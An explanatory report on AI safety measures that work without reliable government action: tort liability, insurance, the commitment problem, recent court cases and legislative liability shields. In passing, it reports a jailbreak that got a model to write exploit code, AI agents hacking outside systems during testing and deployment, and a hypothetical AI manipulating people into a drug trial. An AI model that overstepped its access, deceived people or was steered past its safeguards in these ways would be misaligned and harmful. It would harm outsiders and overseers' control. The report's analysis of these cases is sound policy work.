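# AI safety measures designed to work without reliable government action

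## What does it mean for a safety measure not to depend on government?

AI safety policy covers the rules, institutions and incentives that people propose to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most proposals rely on a government to pass rules, hire agency staff who understand the technology, and oversee the companies for years. A smaller group of proposals is meant to work even if the government does not do its part. These include lawsuits, compulsory insurance, private auditing and binding contracts.

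The companies in question are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no settled definition of exactly which companies count. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would include any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Thomas concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. Anthropic has proposed financial triggers instead.

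Plans for AI companies usually assume a working regulator, for good reason. A company pays for any extra testing itself and may lose customers to a less careful rival, yet much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Outsiders also know far less about a model than its developer does. A penalty after a catastrophe comes too late, so somebody has to check the model beforehand.

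The FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the US House on July 23, 2026, follows this reasoning. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to produce model cards (short documents describing a model), maintain risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that vary by the developer's size. All of these requirements assume that someone will respond to what developers disclose. An incident report, for example, does little good unless an office receives it, someone there can tell a serious incident from a trivial one, and that person's superiors are willing to act.

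### Two ways a government can be unreliable

A government can fail to act, or it can act erratically. The United States did both in 2026.

The House Science Committee advanced ten bipartisan AI bills on June 25, according to the congressional news site Legis1. The committee's own record shows that it approved one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by September 17 eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor, where the whole House votes. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee.

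The House could legislate about AI when its leaders chose to. In February they scheduled a vote on a small-business AI bill, which Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* described as one of the few AI measures to get that far. In mid-September the House passed a bill on data centers' effect on energy costs, but nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed. Members instead left early and would not return until after the November midterm elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). At the end of the month Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues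 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

As of early December, the law has not changed, but Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard could follow. However, bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the summer's bills will have to start again unless both chambers pass them in the few weeks left.

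The erratic action came from the executive branch. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar every foreign national from both, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos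 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

A jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, triggered the order. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the danger was small, but if its results are right, the order removed two products from the market over an ability that anyone could get elsewhere.

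After talks, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on June 26 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Axios reported that it was still unclear what the company had done about access by foreign nationals, the stated subject of the order (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request. Thomas describes the restrictions on both companies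 as ad hoc and says informal negotiations ended them.

No published rule would have let a developer or a customer predict the order or know what would end it. The government could still be seen as doing its job, since officials learned of a possible danger, moved within days and came away with a stronger safeguard. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. As of early December, Congress had not created one. The controls on these two models are gone, but the risk that Bove pointed to in July remains: the government could switch models off whenever it sees fit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office whose researchers tested the new filter, was also still waiting for a statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced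 by House Science* (2026) reported that the June package included a bill to provide one.

Government inaction and erratic government action threaten different kinds of safety measure. A scheme that relies on government inspectors fails if nobody funds them. A scheme with private funding and staff can survive government inaction, but an official with broad emergency powers can still override it.

### The commitment problem

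Even a government that means well today may not follow through later, because it is hard to commit now to something that one will later have reason not to do. This is called the commitment problem.

A parent driving two quarrelling children to the beach threatens to turn the car around if they fight again. The parent wants to go to the beach too, and turning around would spoil everyone's day, so when the next fight starts, the parent keeps driving. The children keep fighting because they already know the parent won't turn around.

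Governments get into the same position with flood plains. Suppose a government announces that it will never pay to rebuild houses there. If people believed the announcement, few of them would build. But after a flood, homeless families are on the news, and paying is both kind and popular. Builders expect this, so they build anyway. This can happen even if the officials were sincere when they made the announcement.

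A promise to halt any AI model that fails a safety test is easy to keep until a model fails. At that point, the developer may have billions of dollars at stake and a foreign competitor close behind, while the harm is still hypothetical. A developer who expects officials to give way also has less reason to prepare for the test. The usual remedies are to penalize breaking the promise or to give the decision to someone with less reason to break it. Economists use the second remedy to explain why central banks are independent.

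### Four questions to ask of any measure

"Dependence on government" here means a measure's need for officials, legislators or judges to act, or to refrain from acting, at some later time. It comes in degrees, and four questions bring most of it out:

1. What must government do once, to create the measure?
2. What must government keep doing for the measure to work?
3. What must government refrain from doing?
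4. Who can undo the measure, and at what cost to themselves?

Compulsory car insurance is a simple test case. It takes one statute, which bars people from driving without a policy that pays anyone they injure. Massachusetts was the first state to require this, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

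After that, regulators have fairly little to do. Police and registry clerks check that drivers have a policy. State insurance regulators oversee insurers' solvency and treatment of customers, but CSIS notes that they do not generally direct which risks the industry takes on. No official has to judge how dangerous a particular driver is, because insurers do that when they set the premium, and they have a financial reason to get it right. Car insurers also funded some of the safety research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959, and carmakers have long designed vehicles with its crash-test ratings in mind.

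Car insurance depends much more on courts than on a state's insurance department. An insurer pays an injured pedestrian because a court would otherwise order the driver to pay, and the size of an out-of-court settlement follows what both sides think a judge or jury would award. Courts also enforce the policy if the insurer refuses to honor it. Insurers could refuse almost any claim if the courts closed for a year, whereas most claims would probably still be paid if only the insurance department closed.

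The government also has to leave certain things alone. If a legislature capped damages at a trivial sum, drivers would still have to carry insurance, but it would pay victims very little. Requiring insurers to charge every driver the same premium would have a subtler effect, since victims would still be compensated but careful drivers would no longer pay less.

Any state legislature could repeal its car insurance requirement by an ordinary vote. The main political deterrent is that repeal would anger injured people, who would be left suing drivers with no money, and insurers, who would lose customers. New Hampshire, however, manages without the requirement.

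The FRONTIER Act would also take one statute to create, but government officials would then have to keep reading reports and acting on them, year after year. A president or a Congress that disliked the law could largely disable it without repealing it by leaving posts empty, and few voters would notice.

### Needing no regulator and needing no state

Car insurance can work without a government expert on safe driving, but not without a state, because it depends on a statute and on courts. When people describe a measure as "private" or "market-based", they often confuse not needing government expertise with not needing a state.

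American fire codes are another example. Private bodies write them, chiefly the International Code Council and the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896. Yet CSIS points out that the model codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Similarly, two companies can draft a contract without any official, but if one breaks it, the other has to go to court to enforce it.

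Measures that need no government at all are rarer and tend to rest on reputation or self-interest. After the June standoff, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. No statute created the effort and no court enforces it, so any of the companies can leave. When it announced the effort, Anthropic also asked for strong regulation to codify such rules and apply them equally to all frontier developers. Cooperation of this kind is still subject to antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to, so Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for coordination on safety.

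Most of the proposals for AI need a state but not an expert regulator. They replace the continuing need for capable, willing officials with a need for something else, usually a court or a statute that stays in force. Critics reply that this only shifts the dependence.

The proposals fall into several groups. Liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue its developer, and compulsory insurance requires the developer to insure against those claims. Some laws contain self-executing triggers, which take effect when a stated condition is met, or sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Other designs keep a public regulator but make it harder for politicians to dismiss its leaders or cut its budget. A self-regulatory organization is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. An independent verification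 organization is a government-licensed private auditor that checks developers against safety goals. Companies can also bind themselves through public promises, their corporate structure, or contracts with customers, investors and one another.

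## Can lawsuits make AI developers careful?

Anyone injured by an AI system can already sue its developer under tort law, which lets people recover money for harm that someone else wrongfully caused. American judges made most of this law case by case, and it covers new industries by default, so these suits don't require an AI statute or a regulator. They do depend on working courts and on legislatures not giving AI companies immunity.

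Compensation comes after the harm, so it improves safety only if the prospect of paying makes a developer more careful beforehand. That depends on how likely victims are to win and how much of the damage the developer could afford to pay for.

### What a victim has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. This means showing that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as injury or property damage.

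*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company whose researchers ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. A business that lost its computers would have little trouble showing damage. It could also easily show duty, since everyone must take reasonable care not to damage other people's property. It could show causation if investigators could trace the worm to the lab. The main dispute would be over breach, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have built better containment or skipped the test. The court would consider expert opinion, any safety statute the company had broken, and what other developers normally do.

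Under strict liability, the business would not have to prove breach, and the company would pay even if its containment was the best available. Courts apply this rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. They weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, but courts rarely add to it. Courts also seldom apply the rule to an object its maker has handed over to others, so it fits a worm that escapes from a lab better than one a customer writes with a released model.

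Under product liability, the law on defective goods, a developer's liability depends on the product rather than the developer's conduct. A plaintiff might argue that the model's design was defective because it lacked a safeguard, or that the developer failed to warn about a danger. Lawyers often call this strict liability too, but it mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, and the mix varies by state. Product liability also applies only if the model counts as a product, and courts have mostly said that software does not, unless it is part of a physical object.

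People disagree about which liability rule suits AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying negligence are unlikely to consider the most important decision, whether to release the model at all. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability when somebody jailbreaks its model and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would not hold. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so following best practice may not be enough, and Weil wants developers to pay for the harm even when they have followed it.

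Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, also favors strict liability for now. She told Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that she expects the law to shift to negligence once AI has its equivalent of seat belts and airbags. Ramakrishnan's law review article on the companies that build these models gives a qualified defense of negligence as the most general and flexible claim available.

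Another objection to strict liability is its cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that the opacity of AI systems makes negligence hard to prove, but argues that a developer's liability insurance would often cover injuries already covered by the victim's health insurance. Customers pay for this duplication through higher prices. Strict liability would increase the duplication by allowing many more claims to succeed, which could leave the public worse off unless the gain in safety is larger. The argument is theoretical and much stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, where the possible safety gain is enormous and most victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

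### When the damage is more than the developer can pay

In the standard economic model of liability as a deterrent, a firm spends *x* on precautions, an accident then has probability *p(x)*, and the accident would cause a loss of *L*. The expected total cost to society is *x + p(x)L*. Officials don't have to know which precautions are worthwhile, because a firm that would always have to pay for the whole loss faces that same total, and will keep adding precautions until another dollar spent saves only a dollar of expected harm.

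However, a firm can lose no more than its assets, *A*. If *A* is smaller than *L*, the firm minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, at least for the part of the damage it cannot pay.

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in assets risks causing an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.5 billion a year would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 2% to 1%.

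| Whose loss | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | Expected yearly loss with it | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The developer, under strict liability | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| The developer, under a perfectly enforced negligence rule | $0.4 billion | $0 | $0.4 billion |

The precaution costs $0.5 billion and is worth twice that to society. Under strict liability, however, it would save the developer only $0.2 billion, so the developer skips it. The developer would need assets of at least $50 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

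Negligence gives a developer somewhat more incentive to take the precaution, which is a problem for advocates of strict liability. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability instead of half. The precaution would then pay for itself at assets of $25 billion. But this only works if a court can tell afterwards that the precaution was reasonable and that the developer left it out, which Weil and Geistfeld expect plaintiffs to struggle to prove.

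The biggest frontier developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so for them the gap opens only at larger losses. But much of a young AI company's value lies in its expected future profits, and a catastrophe it caused would wipe out a good part of that value just as the claims arrived. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a loss ten times bigger costs it nothing more. Compulsory insurance might close some of the gap, if insurers are willing to sell enough coverage.

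### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. He would have courts award them when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough willing volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The harm is small enough for a court to compensate, but it shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to reach a goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the responsible company pay for taking that larger risk as well as for the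 injuries.

The more often near misses occur, the smaller each award needs to be. If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, each award must be *(L − A)/n*, an equal share of the loss the developer could not pay. In the earlier example the unpayable part is $80 billion. With ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would be $8 billion, and the yearly probability of a near miss would be about 20%. A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer $0.8 billion a year in expected punitive damages, plus the $0.2 billion from before. The total of $1 billion equals the precaution's full value to society, so the developer would now buy it.

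With only two near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $40 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Weil makes the same point with larger numbers. If there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they probably won't be enough for the most extreme risks. Some dangers may give no warning at all. The remedy also works only if precautions reduce both near misses and catastrophes. A developer could instead train away the small, visible failures and leave the underlying flaw, which would reduce the damages it pays without making a catastrophe less likely.

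Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which would exclude a developer that followed best practice. A state legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. An $8 billion award to a few injured trial participants would far exceed that ratio. The Court lets judges consider harm that nearly happened, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it limited this to harm that could have befallen the plaintiff, which would exclude harm to nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe. A jury would also have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that never happened, and Weil wants technical researchers to develop methods for estimating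 it.

Incidents that could qualify for this treatment have already happened. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that in 2026, 700 OpenAI agents working together hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies. Under ordinary tort rules, a victim could recover its own losses, perhaps the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. That would be a trivial sum for any of the three developers, and AI companies that do business with one another have reasons not to sue.

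### From injury to judgment

The model above assumes that the victim sues and wins. Many victims won't, often because they can't prove causation. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Even when the victim knows, the developer can blame the criminal. Courts generally hold that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers have warned publicly about misuse for years, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and that states have split over whether gun makers should be liable for shootings. States could also split over AI developers' liability.

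Lawsuits can also take several years, and sometimes decades, to go from filing to final judgment. A developer may release and retire many models in that time. Federal courts already have a persistent backlog and no new judges on the way, according to *Pro Se Automation*, a paper on people who use generative AI to bring cases without a lawyer. If AI makes suing cheaper, that backlog could grow.

Most viable claims settle before judgment. The threat of a long, expensive suit can still influence a company, and a settlement costs it money. But settlements often have confidential terms and produce no ruling, so other developers don't learn what a court would have required of them.

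Some harms give nobody a usable legal claim. Election interference and misinformation rarely injure one person in a way a court can compensate. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds the case of a developer that publishes details of its training methods, which helps slower rivals catch up and pushes the leading companies to rush. If one of those companies causes an accident, no victim could realistically sue the developer that published the details. Foreign developers may have no assets an American court can seize, and governments are often immune from suit. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no functioning courts left, and possibly no one to sue.

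### Evidence from cars and hospitals

Nobody can yet measure whether lawsuits make AI safer, but economists have studied how liability affects other kinds of accident, usually by comparing US states before and after a change in the law. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used almost three decades of data and found that no-fault laws, which restrict drivers' ability to sue one another, led to more traffic deaths. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, 2022) compared five states that had capped damages for pain and suffering in medical cases with states that had not, and found that hospital patients suffered more avoidable complications after the caps.

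By contrast, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) found that several kinds of limits on lawsuits were associated with fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. Their explanation is that liability raises the price of products that save lives, such as medicines and safety equipment, so people buy fewer of them.

The most relevant finding for AI may be that malpractice liability plays at most a modest role in improving treatment, as Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena concluded in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016). They suspected that this is because courts judge doctors mainly by what other doctors do. Doctors' practice seemed to respond more when states changed the legal standard itself. If courts judge AI developers by industry custom, liability may likewise bring laggards up to the norm without improving the norm, which supports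 Weil's complaint about negligence. All of these studies, though, concern frequent accidents with identifiable victims and losses that defendants or their insurers can usually pay, so they provide little evidence on rare catastrophes.

### What has reached the courts

So far, few American court cases have involved the kind of harm that frontier safety policy is about. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched an official archive of federal court opinions up to April 2026 and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was a tool in the litigation, for example when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property.

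Only 38 opinions, or 6.8%, were about harmful conduct of the sort tort law covers. Even these include a case about a company that used another firm's AI service without paying for it, and one about a railroad that allegedly relied on automated track checks instead of fencing. Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the court record. Many suits end before a judge considers the harm, because the customer agreed to arbitration or cannot show a concrete injury. The count leaves out state courts, where many injury suits begin, and cases that ended without a written opinion, so it understates the amount of litigation. But it supports one of Yu and Hutson's conclusions, that courts rarely hear about a risk until it has injured somebody.

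The best-known exceptions concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* called the ruling a complete game-changer. But the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

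Lawsuits like this one may not develop the case law much further. In January 2026 the parties to a similar suit in Texas announced a settlement that they expected to resolve the related cases too, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Settling may have been the best result for the families, but it means no jury will decide whether the chatbot's design was defective.

In October, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a lawsuit by a woman who says that ChatGPT assisted the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University, Mealey's (2026) reported. OpenAI argues that product liability doesn't apply to communication or that the Constitution protects it, and that Florida imposes no duty to prevent third parties' conduct. If the judge accepted the last argument, plaintiffs in Florida would struggle to hold any developer responsible for what its users do.

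Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a small news site's summary of Reuters reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson reportedly said that the company paused training of its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If so, this is the clearest sign yet that a lawsuit can change a frontier developer's behavior, although OpenAI was also under pressure over its agents' hacking at the time. The attorney general is an elected official, and a successor could drop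 the suit.

### Proposals for stronger liability

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than regulation. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, with few precedents on how careful a developer has to be or how to divide blame between developer and user. Justice Department enforcement would depend on officials' willingness to act, whereas an injured person can sue without their approval.

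Several bills would settle some of the open questions:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). A business that deploys someone else's system could get a suit against it dismissed if the developer is available and solvent, as the law firm note Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. Victims of a bankrupt developer might therefore still have someone to sue.
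- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported the same month. It was still a draft when she announced it.

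The two Senate bills lapse in January, when this Congress ends.

The most ambitious proposal is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12-month period.

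Much of the bill deals with the obstacles plaintiffs face. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Developers could not force victims into arbitration or use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), written for state legislatures, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

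These provisions would make cases much easier to win, but they wouldn't increase what a bankrupt developer can pay. The strict liability bill applies only when harm is catastrophic, which is when the damage is most likely to exceed what a developer can pay. The institute's list of key provisions includes neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages for near misses. In the worked example, the developer would still save only $0.2 billion a year from a precaution worth $1 billion.

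### A lawsuit to stop development

Four nonprofit groups are trying to avoid the problem of unpayable damages by asking for an injunction, a court order that would stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, according to the Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

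The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts halt unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices that the complaint calls unlawful include using AI systems to improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack outsiders or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also quotes the companies' executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

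An injunction would take effect before the harm, so it wouldn't depend on the developer having enough assets to pay damages or on the courts surviving the harm. But the plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. California lets private parties use this law only if they have lost money or property, and the groups claim that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources from other work. They must then persuade a judge that developing a technology is unlawful when no statute forbids it.

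Even a win would bring back much of the dependence on government that liability is supposed to avoid. A state judge with no technical staff would have to do a regulator's job of deciding what counts as a new model, checking that five companies had stopped working on them, and judging when it was safe to start again. Developers outside the case, including foreign ones, could carry on. The companies also face legal pressure in the opposite direction, from a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

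## Can a legislature or a court take liability away?

Suing an AI developer doesn't require a new statute, but judges must be willing to apply existing legal claims to new facts, for example by treating a chatbot as a product. Legislators can also restrict or remove those claims, and they have often done so.

A state legislature can abolish most claims under its own law by an ordinary vote, and Congress can do it for all fifty states at once. Lawmakers may lose little political support by doing so, because most of the people who would lose their claims haven't been injured yet and don't know they will be, while the industry knows what it would gain. Much of the organized resistance comes from trial lawyers, who earn their living from these claims. State constitutions also offer some protection, and the Illinois Supreme Court struck down caps on malpractice damages under its state's constitution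 in 2010. But no legislature can promise that a later one won't grant immunity, so a developer deciding how much to spend on safety might reasonably expect lawmakers to rescue the industry after a ruinous verdict.

Lawmakers can weaken liability in several ways:

- Immunity bars a type of claim outright.
- A damage cap lets victims sue but limits what they collect. In 1975 California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical cases at $250,000. Legislators did not vote to raise the cap until 2022, by which time inflation had removed about four-fifths of its value. Congress has also capped the nuclear industry's liability.
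- A safe harbor protects firms that meet a stated standard.
- Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state law on the same matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter blocked an injured patient's state-law claims against its maker.
- A higher burden of proof keeps the claim but makes it harder to win.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, would protect the auditors it licenses through both immunity and a higher burden of proof. Under the text tracked by LegiScan, nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not". The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the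 law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Victims could still sue the developer, but not an auditor that was merely careless.

### The gun makers' shield

In 1998 New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry, and dozens of other cities and counties followed. They argued that manufacturers left out safety features and supplied dealers who sold guns into the illegal market. They wanted compensation for police and hospital costs, and some also wanted courts to change how the industry sold guns.

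Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2005. In its findings, Congress objected that the plaintiffs were using courts to get around legislatures. The same objection would apply to anyone who sues AI developers because Congress won't regulate them.

The act bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over harm from someone else's criminal or unlawful use of a gun. It also required courts to dismiss pending suits. New York City had sued in 2000, and a federal appeals court threw out its case in 2008.

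A victim can still sue over a defect that makes a gun go off when dropped, or sue a dealer who hands a gun to someone obviously dangerous. Victims can also sue companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby cause the injury. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used this exception against Remington, which made the killer's rifle. They argued that its militaristic advertising broke Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. The state's supreme court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington had gone bankrupt by then, so its insurers paid. Mexico relied on the same exception, but in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected its suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided illegal gun sales.

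A similar statute for AI would bar many of the lawsuits that matter most for safety, those in which a criminal misused a model. Florida's suit against OpenAI rests on the same kind of trade practices law as the Sandy Hook case, so it might fit a similar exception, but an ordinary negligence claim by a shooting victim probably would not.

### Section 230

Congress protected online platforms much earlier in their history. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The judge reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, a rival that didn't moderate, had escaped liability in a similar case in 1991. The two rulings gave platforms a legal reason not to remove anything.

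Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to reverse that ruling, and it became law in 1996. Section 230 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It separately protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

Judges then read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received many threats after an anonymous user posted his phone number on fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after it knew about the posts. Congress had not explicitly addressed that situation, and another court could have held that a platform must act once someone warns it.

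Section 230 never covered federal crimes or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Plaintiffs can also sue over what a platform itself does. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer is probably not passing on information that someone else provided, and both Cox and Wyden have said that the law shouldn't protect chatbots. But a developer could argue that a particular answer only repeats a web page, and courts can extend an immunity well beyond the problem that prompted it, as happened in *Zeran*.

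### California's certification shield

California's SB 813 originally proposed protection from liability in exchange for private oversight. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defense against claims that a system caused personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

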